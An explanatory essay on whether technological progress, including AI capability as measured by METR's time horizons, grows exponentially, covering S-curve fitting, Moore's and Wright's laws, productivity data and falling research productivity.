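# Is technological progress exponential, and does it rest on more hardware or on new methods?

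## What does it mean for progress to be exponential?

Exponential growth is growth by a constant factor per unit of time. A savings account that earns 3% a year grows exponentially, and so does a quantity that doubles every two years. The best-known example in technology is the number of transistors (tiny electronic switches) on a computer chip, which grew exponentially for decades. Researchers have since reported similar growth in the computation used for artificial intelligence (AI) and in the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. They disagree about whether these trends are exponential, and about how much of the improvement comes from more and cheaper hardware rather than better methods of using it.

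### Four growth curves

Arguments about technological progress mostly involve four curves. In the formulas below, y is the quantity, t is time and the other letters are constants. On a logarithmic axis, equal multiples take up equal space, so the distance from 1 to 10 is the same as the distance from 10 to 100.

| Growth | Formula | Speed of growth | On an ordinary axis | On a logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
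| Linear | y = a + bt | b | Straight line | Rises ever less steeply |
| Exponential | y = a·e^(kt) | k·y | Bends upward | Straight line |
| Logistic (S-shaped) | y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))) | k·y·(1 − y/L) | Bends upward, then levels off at L | Nearly straight at first, then flattens |
| Hyperbolic | y = C / (T − t) | y²/C | Shoots up to infinity at date T | Bends upward, also to infinity at T |

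Linear growth adds the same amount every year, while exponential growth adds an amount proportional to the current quantity, y. Logistic growth multiplies that proportional amount by (1 − y/L), where L is the quantity's ceiling. This factor stays close to 1 while y is far below L and falls to zero at the ceiling. On an ordinary axis, the logistic curve is steepest at the inflection point t₀, where y is half of L. By then, its percentage growth rate has already fallen to half its starting value, which is visible only on a logarithmic axis.

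In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings occur before the date T. No physical quantity can double infinitely many times, so any real hyperbolic trend must break before T. The curve comes up in discussions of progress because it describes a process in which improvement speeds up further improvement.

A doubling time of D months corresponds to a yearly factor of 2^(12/D). METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures their "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in 50% of attempts. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) gives METR's headline finding as a doubling every seven months since 2019, which is a factor of 2^(12/7), or about 3.3, per year. Over ten years this would compound to a factor of about 145,000, whereas a doubling every two years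 gives 32. Small errors in the doubling time also compound. If it is eight months instead of seven, the ten-year factor drops to about 33,000. The doubling time in months is 12 divided by the base-2 logarithm of the yearly factor, so growth of ten times a year, the pace that the forum post *METR Time Horizons* reports for early 2026, means a doubling every 3.6 months.

### Why early data cannot settle the shape

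Suppose one quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year, while two others follow logistic curves with the same starting value and the same k, one with a ceiling of 1,000 and the other with a ceiling of 100,000.

| Year | Exponential | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 32 | 31.0 | 32.0 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,014 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 24,681 |

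After five years, the quantity has grown about thirtyfold and the curves are still within about 3% of each other, less than the error in most measurements of technology. Ten years later, the exponential is 34 times as high as the lower S-curve.

Early data reveal a great deal about the growth rate k but almost nothing about the ceiling L, because growth has barely begun to slow. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) constructs S-curves that are exactly exponential until the quantity reaches half its ceiling, so even perfect measurements up to that point could not show where the ceiling lies. The paper also tests a true logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, estimating the ceiling from five noisy points before the inflection. The average estimate over 500 repetitions was 0.88, which is close to the true value, but the procedure assumed from the start that the ceiling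 lay between 0 and 2, so a guess made with no data would have averaged 1. Sandberg and his co-authors warn that the uncertainty in any single trial is far larger than in the average.

Forecasters who fit S-curves to unfinished trends tend to place the inflection point close to the present. The geologist M. King Hubbert predicted in 1956 that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and many later forecasts put the peak just ahead while production kept rising. A close fit to past data does not make the forecast reliable. *Asymptotic estimates of SARS-CoV-2 infection counts and their sensitivity to stochastic perturbation* fitted logistic curves to French COVID-19 counts from March 2020. The fits explained more than 99% of the variation in every case, but the extrapolations were still highly sensitive to the last day's figure.

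The same thing has happened with AI. Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons and got an inflection point of 6 June 2025, months before they published in February 2026. They presented this as a plausible alternative to exponential growth and said that data alone could not rule out either. The next model released exceeded their curve, as Scott Alexander recounts in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026). This may be partly because they minimised errors in the horizon itself, so the few recent models with long horizons dominated the result. METR instead fits the logarithm of the horizon, which gives early models equal weight.

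The miss is evidence against that particular S-curve, but it does not establish that progress is exponential. A separate reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, found that four curves, including one that levels off, fitted the time horizons equally well but gave diverging forecasts. A more demanding test, used in Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, is to fit each curve to part of the record and see how well it predicts the rest.

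Knowing what will eventually slow a trend helps most in predicting when it will end, as Sandberg and colleagues and Alexander both say. For anyone without that knowledge, Alexander suggests expecting a trend to last about as long again as it already has. By this rule, an AI trend that began seven years ago has a 1 − 7/9, or 22%, chance of ending within the next two years. Alexander admits he doesn't know what the underlying probability distribution would even mean for AI, so the figure is best taken as a caution against predicting the end too early.

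### Moore's law and natural units

Whether growth is exponential also depends on what is growing. Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, chose a quantity that anyone could count, the number of components per chip at which each component costs least. Putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of the package over more of them, but past a certain number too many chips come out faulty. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, put the lowest-cost number at about 50, observed that it was doubling every year, and projected that it would reach 65,000 by 1975.

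In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), Moore lowered his forecast to a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade. Most people know Moore's law in this form. The name is also used more loosely for any exponential fall in a technology's cost over time, whereas Wright's law relates the fall in cost to cumulative production.

Moore's reason for the revision bears directly on whether progress rests on hardware or methods. Yearly doubling from 1959 to 1975 implied growth of about 65,000 times, which was the product of three factors. Larger chips contributed a factor of about 20 and finer lines a factor of about 32. The remaining factor of roughly 100 came from what Moore called "circuit and device cleverness", meaning designs that wasted less of the surface. This was the largest of the three, but Moore thought such designs could add at most another factor of four,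 so he expected overall growth to slow.

A claim of constant-factor growth needs what statisticians call a ratio scale, which has a true zero, so twice the number means twice the quantity. Transistor counts and prices are both measured on ratio scales. Degrees Celsius form only an interval scale, because the gap from 10 to 20 equals the gap from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A league table shows only the order of the teams and not how far apart they are.

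### Does AI ability have a scale?

Gregory Lewis (August 2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that AI ability lacks even an interval scale. If one pupil scores 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test and another scores 4, the first is probably better at mathematics, but nobody would say 50% better. The gap would have been different if the test's author had included more hard questions or more easy ones. AI benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, have the same problem. They can rank models, but they can't show that ability improved more from last year's model to this year's than it did in the step before. Without that, claims that ability is accelerating or growing exponentially have no basis.

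Lewis's main evidence is a pair of graphs. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research group Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks, has risen roughly in a straight line, while METR's time horizon has risen exponentially. Lewis argues that the two graphs show essentially the same progress on different vertical scales. On METR's own tasks, the time horizon roughly doubles with each additional six percentage points of tasks solved, so progress by the same models on the same tasks looks steady when plotted as a percentage and exponential when plotted as a time horizon.

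Lewis suggests that the exponential comes from measuring tasks by how long they take people. That time seems to multiply with each step up in difficulty. An adult recalls a times table in a second, but might need weeks with the textbooks to answer one question from a doctoral exam. If this pattern holds, a model that climbs steadily in difficulty will show exponential growth in hours.

Lewis also argues that treating ability as proportional to time horizon leads to an absurd result. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had 719. If ability were proportional to the horizon, that one upgrade would be a greater advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. This argument is weaker than it looks, because every fast exponential has the same property. When a count doubles every two years, the last two years add as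 much as all the years before them, and nobody takes that as a refutation of Moore's law. The argument works only for readers who already feel that ability has grown more evenly, and Lewis allows that such feelings might be logarithmic, as human hearing is.

The best reply is to measure things that have their own units, rather than ability in general. In *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (2026), Lizka Vaintrob makes much the same complaint about benchmark scores as Lewis, but she exempts measures that estimate real quantities, such as time horizons, the profits that AI agents earn, and how much faster people work with AI than without it. Employers buy labour by the hour, so the length of a task matters to them whether or not it tracks intelligence. Lewis partly agrees, and thinks economic measures are the least bad. He also points out that gains on one of these measures convert only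 loosely into gains on another. While time horizons grew from about one hour to five, METR's studies of working programmers found that AI's effect on their speed ranged from a 20% loss to a 20% gain, with many caveats.

The reply works when the unit is what we care about. For example, there is a definite answer to whether the cost of a given result, or the computing it requires, halves every year. But "AI is getting exponentially smarter" still has no clear meaning. Even when the unit is a good one, a trend may not continue. One commenter on Lewis's essay recommended revenue as a measure, then noted that if its current trend continued, Anthropic's revenue would equal the rest of the world's economic output in about three years.

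### Compute, training and inference

Computing work has an especially clear unit, the FLOP, which is one arithmetic operation on numbers with fractional parts. Training compute is the total FLOP used to create a model. The European Union's AI Act places extra requirements on general-purpose models whose training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, as GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* explains. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, training compute has grown exponentially since 2012, and the largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025.

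A language model such as Claude or ChatGPT is a program with a vast number of adjustable values. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model predicts the next fragment of a text, and the training procedure adjusts the values to make the true continuation more probable. Pretraining loss, also known as log-perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the fragment that came next. A model that always gave the right fragment a probability of one in four would have a loss of ln 4, about 1.39.

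Scaling laws are fitted formulas that predict this loss from training compute, model size and the amount of data. A simple version is loss = E + A·C^(−α), where C is training compute and E is a floor that more compute can't lower. The exponent α is small. If it were 0.05, ten times the compute would shrink the gap between the loss and the floor by only 11%, so loss can fall slowly even when compute grows exponentially.

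Better methods change the formula, so a developer can reach the same loss with less compute. If a new method needs 10^24 FLOP where the old one needed 3 × 10^24, its compute-equivalent gain is 3. This measure puts gains from methods and hardware on the same ratio scale. It does not measure ability, and Lewis is right that ten times the effective compute need not make a model ten times as capable.

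After pretraining, developers train the model with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. They use RL to produce reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1-preview, in September 2024, and Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* reports that every major general-purpose model now goes through this kind of training.

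Inference means running a finished model, and inference compute is the FLOP the model uses for each answer. Generating each piece of text takes compute, so a reasoning model that writes pages of intermediate steps uses far more than a model that answers at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes using more compute for inference as widespread among developers. When a reasoning model outscores its predecessor, the gain may come from RL training, from the extra compute used for each answer, or from both.

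## Do most technologies improve exponentially?

Most technologies with long price records have become cheaper by a roughly constant percentage each year, although for many the percentage is small. But economy-wide productivity in most rich countries seems to have risen by constant amounts since the Second World War, rather than constant percentages.

### Testing six laws on 62 technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, found that exponential improvement is common, although Bill Gates once called it rare and said that computing had spoiled people into expecting it. The researchers measured progress by the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit, and collected data on 62 technologies, including industrial chemicals, solar panels, computer memory, aluminium and beer. They used every series they could find with at least ten unbroken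 years of cost and production figures for a unit that stayed the same. The longest series ran for 39 years.

They compared six proposed laws. In the table, c is unit cost, t is time, q is the amount produced in a year and Q is the total produced so far. The other letters are constants that differ between technologies.

| Law | What cost depends on | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Moore | Time | ln c = a − m·t |
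| Wright | Total production so far | ln c = a − w·ln Q |
| Lagged Wright | Total production a year earlier | As Wright, with last year's Q |
| Goddard | This year's production (economies of scale) | ln c = a − s·ln q |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Total and yearly production | ln c = a − w·ln Q − s·ln q |
| Nordhaus | Time and total production | ln c = a − m·t − w·ln Q |

Wright's law is the oldest rule for how technologies improve. The aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported in 1936 that aircraft became cheaper as manufacturers built more of them, because workers gained experience and had better tools. According to *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016), Wright considered only the manufacture of a fixed design. Later researchers applied his rule to whole industries, where new designs also reduce costs.

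Nagy and colleagues tested the laws on data they had held back. For each technology, they chose a year, fitted each law to the earlier data, and forecast the cost in every later year on record. Then they moved the starting year forward and repeated the process. The laws that use production had an advantage, because their forecasts used the actual later production figures, which a real forecaster would also have to predict.

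Nordhaus's law fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it. Of the other five laws, Wright's gave the best forecasts, closely followed by Moore's. Goddard's was less accurate over short periods, which suggests that accumulated experience matters as well as the size of factories. The choice of law made little difference overall, as forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws.

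Forecast errors grew quickly as forecasts extended further ahead. The square root of the logarithmic error rose linearly, by about 2.5% a year. Using Moore's law and data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error of a factor of two, or a range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a typical error of more than a factor of five, or a range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

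### Why Wright's law and Moore's law nearly tie

Devendra Sahal, a political scientist, had shown in 1979 that the two laws become the same law if production grows exponentially. Suppose that cost falls exponentially and total production rises exponentially:

c = c₀·e^(−mt) and Q = Q₀·e^(gt)

The production equation gives t = ln(Q/Q₀)/g. Substituting this into the cost equation removes time altogether:

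c = c₀·(Q/Q₀)^(−m/g)

This is Wright's law with w = m/g. If the cost of a solar panel falls by about 10% a year (m = 0.10) while total production doubles every three years (g = 0.231), then w is 0.43, and each doubling of production multiplies the cost by 2^(−0.43), or 0.74. The same record can therefore be described as a fall in cost of about 10% a year or of 26% with each doubling of production.

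Nagy and colleagues found that production had grown roughly exponentially in almost all of their series, and that the measured w was close to m/g. Their data therefore contained almost no cases that could distinguish the two laws. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that in the vast majority of cases the two laws erred in the same direction and by similar amounts.

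The two laws give different predictions when the growth rate of production changes. If solar production began to double every two years, Wright's law would imply that costs fall by 14% a year, while Moore's law would still imply 10%. Wright's law also implies that improvement is exponential only while production grows exponentially. If factories held their yearly output constant, total production would take 4.3 years to double, then 8.7, then 17, and each doubling would cut costs by the same 26%.

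Wright's law seems to imply that governments can make a technology cheaper by getting people to build more of it. Farmer took an optimistic view of this in Scientific American's *Moore's Law Found to Apply to Evolution of Technologies Beyond Transistors*. But falling prices also increase sales, so lower costs may cause higher production as much as they result from it. When both changed exponentially, we can't tell from the records which caused the other.

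### How uncertain an extrapolation is

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treated Moore's law as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of cost changes by a fixed average amount, the drift μ, plus a random shock:

ln c(t) = ln c(t−1) + μ + shock

A forecaster using an ordinary trend line expects cost to return to the line after a bad year. If cost follows a random walk, future improvement starts from wherever the last shock left it. Solar prices rose for some years before 2009, partly because materials became more expensive. The solar forecast by Nagy and colleagues follows the long-run trend line, so it begins with a sudden drop from the last recorded price, whereas a random-walk forecast begins at that price.

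Let K be the typical size of a yearly shock and m now the number of yearly changes from which the forecaster estimates the drift. Apart from a correction for short records, the expected squared error of a forecast τ years ahead is:

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast is made. The τ²/m term comes from the error in the estimated drift, which the forecast repeats every year. For a forecast 20 years ahead from five yearly changes, the bracket is 20 + 80, so four-fifths of the expected squared error comes from not knowing the true rate of improvement. With 33 yearly changes, the bracket is 20 + 12. In general, uncertainty about the rate adds more error than the shocks do when the forecast covers more years than the record.

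Under this model, the estimated drift depends only on the first and last points, so adding measurements between them does not improve the estimate. This is a reason to be cautious about AI trends such as METR's time horizons, which go back only to 2019 no matter how many models METR tests.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 6,391 forecasts, each based on six years of data, for 53 technologies and up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce. The model matched the errors once Farmer and Lafond assumed that one year's shock partly carries over into the next. Progress tended to be somewhat slower than forecast more than 11 years ahead, though few records are long enough to test this.

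Solar modules cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. With the carry-over included, the model's median forecast for 2030 is about 15 cents, and its 95% range runs from about 2 cents to $1.20, a factor of about 60. Farmer and Lafond put the chance that the price would not fall at roughly 5%, so a fall was likely but its size was very uncertain. Forecasts are no more certain for faster trends, because the technologies that improved fastest also had the largest shocks.

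### Slow technologies and fast ones

Christopher Magee of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and his co-authors have measured performance as well as cost. *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (Magee, Basnet and colleagues, 2014) covers 28 technologies. *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data* (Benson and Magee, 2015) explains the method. For each technology, the researchers choose a measure of what buyers want from it, such as watts per dollar for solar panels. They then fit an exponential curve to its values over time and call the curve's growth constant, k, the improvement rate. *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* (Triulzi and Magee, 2020) lists the rates for 30 technologies, a selection of which follows.

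| Technology | Measure | k | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid corn | Yield per acre | 0.012 | 1.2% | 58 years |
| Electric motors | Power per kilogram | 0.031 | 3.1% | 22 years |
| Incandescent lamps | Light per dollar | 0.045 | 4.6% | 15 years |
| Combustion engines | Power per kilogram | 0.057 | 5.9% | 12 years |
| Batteries | Energy per kilogram | 0.070 | 7.3% | 10 years |
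| Solar panels | Watts per dollar | 0.095 | 10% | 7.3 years |
| Passenger aircraft | Passenger-miles per hour | 0.122 | 13% | 5.7 years |
| Genome sequencing | Base pairs per dollar | 0.293 | 34% | 2.4 years |
| Processor chips | Transistors per chip | 0.363 | 44% | 1.9 years |
| Wireless communication | Data rate | 0.504 | 66% | 1.4 years |
| Optical communication | Data rate × distance per dollar | 0.651 | 92% | 1.1 years |

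The exponential curve explains at least 80% of the variation in 28 of the 30 series. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Triulzi and Magee used only record-setting data points, which removes every setback, and two of the series have just five points.

For the slow technologies, the fit hardly tests whether improvement is exponential. At 1.2% a year, corn yields rise by about 26% over the 19 years of data, and a straight line between the same endpoints stays within 1% of the exponential. Optical communication improved about 9,000-fold in 14 years at its fitted rate, and no straight line closely approximates that exponential. The case for exponential rather than linear improvement therefore rests mostly on the fast technologies and the longest records.

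Most technologies also improve slowly. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) sorts US patents into 1,757 technologies and estimates how fast each one improves. The estimates range from 1.9% a year for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 228.8% for software that manages computer networks. More than 60% of the technologies improve by less than 12.5% a year, according to a summary by ITIF (2020), an American technology-policy think tank.

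Nobody measured performance in most of these technologies. Their rates are estimated from how central each technology's patents are in the network of patent citations, which is only a rough guide. Among the 30 technologies with measured rates, the patent method gives electronic computation a k of 1.02, three times the measured 0.33. It also overestimates k for ten of the 11 technologies with a measured k below 0.10, so the true share of slow technologies may be even higher.

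### The technologies missing from the data

William Nordhaus, the Yale economist behind one of the six laws, objects that these datasets leave out technologies that failed in the market. "History is written only about the victors," he told Scientific American. The laws therefore cannot predict which of several young energy technologies will succeed.

These results cannot be used to forecast a new invention, because a product needed ten years of production figures to enter the database that Nagy and colleagues used. Someone investing in a product's second year would not have known whether it would last that long.

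Survivorship bias is a much smaller problem for the claim about established technologies, because a technology can survive without improving. Coal has stayed in use for 150 years with no long-run fall in its inflation-adjusted price, while the price of solar modules fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies, and 13 of them showed no statistically significant fall in cost, including crude oil, petrol, cane sugar and nuclear electricity. The other 53 make up 80% of the sample, so "most" is fair for technologies that last long enough to leave a record.

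Survivorship also affects the forecast errors. Farmer and Lafond left those 13 technologies out of their test, using each technology's whole record to decide which to exclude. A forecaster at the time would not have known which declines would last. The published errors therefore probably understate the errors that someone choosing between technologies today would face, although Farmer and Lafond say their basic results changed little when they varied the sample.

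Another flaw in the data has the opposite effect. Unit cost understates progress wherever quality has improved, because a television with a better picture still counts as one television.

### Whole economies seem to grow by constant amounts

Economists measure the technology of a whole economy by its total factor productivity (TFP). The Roots of Progress' *Is growth linear, not exponential?* describes TFP as a technology multiplier that makes capital and labour more productive. In the usual formula, output is A·K^α·L^(1−α), where K is capital, L is hours worked and A is TFP. Economists can't observe A directly, so they calculate it as the part of output that capital and labour do not explain.

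Since Robert Solow's work in the 1950s, textbook models have assumed that total factor productivity (TFP) grows by a constant percentage. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, argues that it grows by a constant amount. If we set American TFP to 1 in 1947, it has since risen by about 0.0245 a year. That was 2.45% growth at the start, but after 40 years TFP had doubled, so the same increase was growth of only about 1.2%. Adding the same amount each year gives a level of 2.8 by 2019, whereas steady growth of 2.45% a year would have given 5.7.

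Philippon tests this with two imaginary forecasters who know American TFP only up to 1983. One fits an exponential curve and the other a straight line, and the two match the known data equally well. Over the next 36 years, the straight line stays close to actual TFP, while the exponential runs far above it. In data for 23 countries from 1890 to 2019, the exponential model's ten-year forecast errors were 30% to 60% larger than the linear model's. Economists have long puzzled over a slowdown in productivity growth, and Philippon attributes the puzzle to their expecting productivity to grow by a constant percentage.

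Even if TFP grows linearly, output per hour grows faster than linearly, because higher productivity makes it worthwhile to invest in more capital, which raises output again. Its percentage growth rate still falls towards zero. Assuming a constant population, American output rises by 59% between 2020 and 2060 in Philippon's additive model and doubles in the exponential model.

Critics say the result depends on how each model treats random shocks. A commenter in *Discussion on Thomas Philippon's paper on TFP growth being linear* summarises one analysis as finding that exponential models do better over longer periods when compared fairly, and that the straight line's recent success has more to do with its error model. This criticism is reasonable, because a model with shocks of constant absolute size would have an advantage on Philippon's data even if its trend were wrong. In those data, yearly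 changes in American TFP varied by about as much in absolute terms after the war as before it, while the variation in percentage growth fell by more than two-thirds.

Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, compared how well exponential and additive growth models forecast total factor productivity ten years ahead. They let the trend in both models drift over time, started with 90% confidence in exponential growth, and updated that confidence according to how well each model forecast. Data up to 1960 could not distinguish between the models, but by the end of the record, in 2022, almost all the confidence had shifted to additive growth. This result held when they let the size of the shocks change at several dates. When they compared central forecasts alone, the additive model's mean squared error was less than half that of the exponential model.

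Two countries do not fit the pattern. The exponential model fits Ireland's data better, though its GDP figures are notoriously distorted, and the evidence for China is ambiguous. Jones and colleagues also could not reject a model that curves upward more gently than an exponential.

### Growth over centuries

The straight line also becomes steeper at times, so growth over long periods resembles an accelerating curve. Philippon finds that British growth became positive between about 1650 and 1700 and sped up around 1830, and that American TFP sped up around 1930, after the spread of electricity. With TFP in 1890 set to 1, Jones and colleagues estimate that the yearly American increment rose from about 0.02 before the 1930s to around 0.07 by 1950.

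Studies of much longer periods have found growth faster than exponential. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Michael Kremer, 1993) showed that for most of history the growth rate of the world's population rose roughly in proportion to its size, a pattern called hyperbolic growth. Kremer's explanation was that more people have more ideas, and better technology feeds more people. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (David Roodman, 2020) fitted a related model with random shocks to estimates of world output over 12,000 years. The model's median path reached infinity in 2047, which Roodman did not take literally.

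These fits contradict Philippon less directly than they seem to, because world output depends on the number of people as well as their productivity, so it can accelerate while TFP rises in a straight line. The early figures are also rough reconstructions, and the recent ones don't fit the hyperbola, because growth in both world population and world output has slowed since the 1960s. Nagy and colleagues note that information technology has also improved faster than exponentially over long periods, and Ray Kurzweil generalized such acceleration into a "law of accelerating returns". Many single technologies improve at a roughly constant percentage rate over a few decades, but whole economies seem to have grown more slowly than exponentially since the war and faster than exponentially over the millennia before it.

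### How exponential parts can make a slower whole

In a hypothetical economy, each unit of output needs fixed amounts of computing and nursing care, and each accounts for half the cost at first. The cost of computing halves every two years, while care never gets cheaper.

| Year | Cost of computing | Cost of care | Output per dollar | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 17% |
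| 4 | 0.125 | 0.50 | 1.60 | 7% |
| 10 | 0.016 | 0.50 | 1.94 | 1% |
| 20 | 0.0005 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.03% |

Computing improves exponentially throughout, but it soon makes up so little of the total cost that further improvement barely raises output per dollar. Output per dollar follows the logistic curve 2/(1 + e^(−kt)), which has a ceiling of 2.

Real economies escape such ceilings by moving more kinds of work onto the technologies that improve quickly. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, model production as a set of tasks that can't easily replace one another, so the slowest-improving tasks, or "weak links", hold back total output. They estimate that machines have improved at least five percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performs. Yet American businesses would have had essentially no growth in total factor productivity from 1950 to 2023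 if they had automated no further tasks, even with the existing machines improving at their historical pace. These estimates are very preliminary because they rely on ChatGPT's answers about how much of each industry's work machines did at different dates, and Jones and Tonetti expect the numbers to change.

If they are broadly right, total productivity depends on how quickly firms automate new tasks, which need not produce a constant percentage growth rate. Similarly, Philippon argues that a better microscope may lead to new medicines, but growth becomes exponential only if those medicines help to build the next microscope, and so on indefinitely.

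Each further gain in knowledge may also be worth less. Philippon observes that if productivity is proportional to the logarithm of knowledge, exponential growth in knowledge raises productivity only linearly. He cites a mechanism proposed by Charles Jones, Tonetti's co-author, in which researchers draw ideas at random and use only the best one. Suppose the quality of ideas follows an exponential distribution, in which good ideas become rarer by a constant factor with each equal step up in quality. The best of 1,000 ideas is then expected to be about 7.5 times as good as the average idea, and the best of a million about 14.4 times as good, so having a thousand times as many ideas slightly less than doubles the quality of the best one.

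## What keeps an exponential trend going?

Long exponential trends have mostly depended on people putting more and more work into them. Chip makers kept up the pace of Moore's law by steadily expanding their research, and factories in the Second World War cut costs partly by building more. Engineers also replaced methods that were nearing their limits, but that alone doesn't explain why the overall trend would be exponential.

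### More researchers for every doubling

If good ideas become rarer as a technology advances, more people must search for them to maintain the same percentage growth. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates that doubling computer chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

The estimate treats the growth rate as the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, the percentage improvement per researcher. In the 2017 version of the paper, Bloom and colleagues added up the research spending of 30 chip makers and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment. They divided the total by the average income of male graduates to find how many researchers the money could have hired. This number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. They assumed the number of transistors per chip doubled every two years over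 the same period, a constant growth rate, so research productivity must have fallen by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year.

They describe the fall with an equation from earlier growth models:

growth rate of A = α·A^(−β)·S

Here A is the level of the technology, S is research effort and α is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly research productivity falls as the technology advances. If β is 0, a fixed number of researchers can sustain exponential growth for ever. If β is positive, A^(−β) shrinks as A rises, and growth stays constant only if S rises fast enough to cancel the shrinkage:

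growth rate of S = β × growth rate of A

Doubling chip density every two years means a continuous growth rate of about 35% a year. Research productivity falls by about 7% a year, so β for chips is 7/35, or 0.2. To hold progress steady, research effort must grow by 0.2 × 35% = 7% a year, which means doubling every ten years. Each doubling of density needs 2^0.2, or about 1.15, times as many researchers as the one before, which compounds to a factor of about 18 over 21 doublings.

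Most other fields need far larger increases in research than chips do. Bloom and colleagues estimate β at 3.4 for the American economy as a whole and at 4.5 or 7.2 for corn yields, depending on which research they count. With a β of 3.4, each time the economy's productivity doubles, it needs about ten times as much research to keep growing at the same rate. Research productivity in chips fell quickly because firms expanded their research so fast, not because chips were unusually hard to improve.

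Research productivity fell in most of the cases that Bloom and colleagues examined, including more than 85% of their sample of American companies. A 2020 follow-up by Böeing and Hünermund extended the finding beyond the United States, according to the blog Nintil. But by one of two measures, research productivity in cotton rose between 1969 and 2009. In cancer medicine, the years of life saved per published study rose until the mid-1980s before falling.

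### Objections to the 18-fold figure

The size of the increase depends heavily on whose research is counted. When Bloom and colleagues weighted each firm's spending by the share of its patents that concerned semiconductors, research productivity fell only 8-fold. A broader measure gave a 26-fold fall. Intel's own spending gives a 347-fold fall, but this is a poor guide to the industry, because in 1971 Intel was a young company with 0.4% of the industry's research. Excluding the single-company figures, β lies between about 0.14 and 0.22.

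Twice as many researchers may produce less than twice as many ideas, because some duplicate each other's work. Bloom and colleagues tested this by replacing the number of researchers, S, with S^0.75, which reduced the yearly fall in research productivity from 6.8% to 5.1%. They also say they may have missed some early research by firms that have since disappeared, which would exaggerate the increase in research effort. Neither correction comes close to eliminating the fall in productivity.

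Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* raises a more basic objection to how they measure output, calling it "rather odd" to treat exponential growth as the normal case. By its count, chip density had doubled 25 times since the early 1970s, so the next doubling would add over 30 million times as much density as the first did. Unsurprisingly, this takes more people. If output is counted in transistors, researchers have become far more productive. Between 1971 and 2014, density rose about three-million-fold and research effort 18-fold, so each researcher was adding roughly 160,000 times as many transistors a year in 2014 as in 1971.

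Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" That is the relevant question here, so growth should be measured in percentages when explaining what sustained Moore's law. In the economy as a whole, research productivity has fallen even when growth is measured in absolute amounts. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon estimate that the yearly increase in American productivity is about three and a half times what it was before the 1930s, whereas research effort has risen 23-fold since that decade.

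Steady growth in chips came with rising research effort, but nobody knows how much slower the growth would have been with less. Research productivity is growth divided by effort, so it falls whenever firms hire more researchers and growth does not speed up, whatever the reason for the hiring. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that established firms may have shifted towards research that protects their market position, which would raise spending without making the technology harder to improve.

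### Learning from production

Cost records can fit Wright's law even if experience does nothing to cut costs. Nordhaus showed why in a small model. Let r be the rate at which cost falls and g the growth rate of production, which is also the growth rate of cumulative production if the growth is exponential:

r = a + b·g

g = d + ε·r

Cost falls at rate a for reasons unrelated to production, and b is the true effect of experience. Demand grows at rate d for its own reasons, and ε measures how strongly buyers respond to lower prices. Solving the two equations gives the slope that a researcher would see on a graph of log cost against log cumulative production:

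r/g = (a + b·d) / (d + ε·a)

This equals b only if a is zero. Suppose that experience has no effect (b = 0), cost falls by 5% a year for other reasons, demand grows by 10% a year on its own, and ε is 1. Production then grows by 15% a year and the slope is 5/15, or one third. Costs fall by 21% with each doubling of cumulative production, close to what Wright reported for aircraft, even though experience caused none of the decline.

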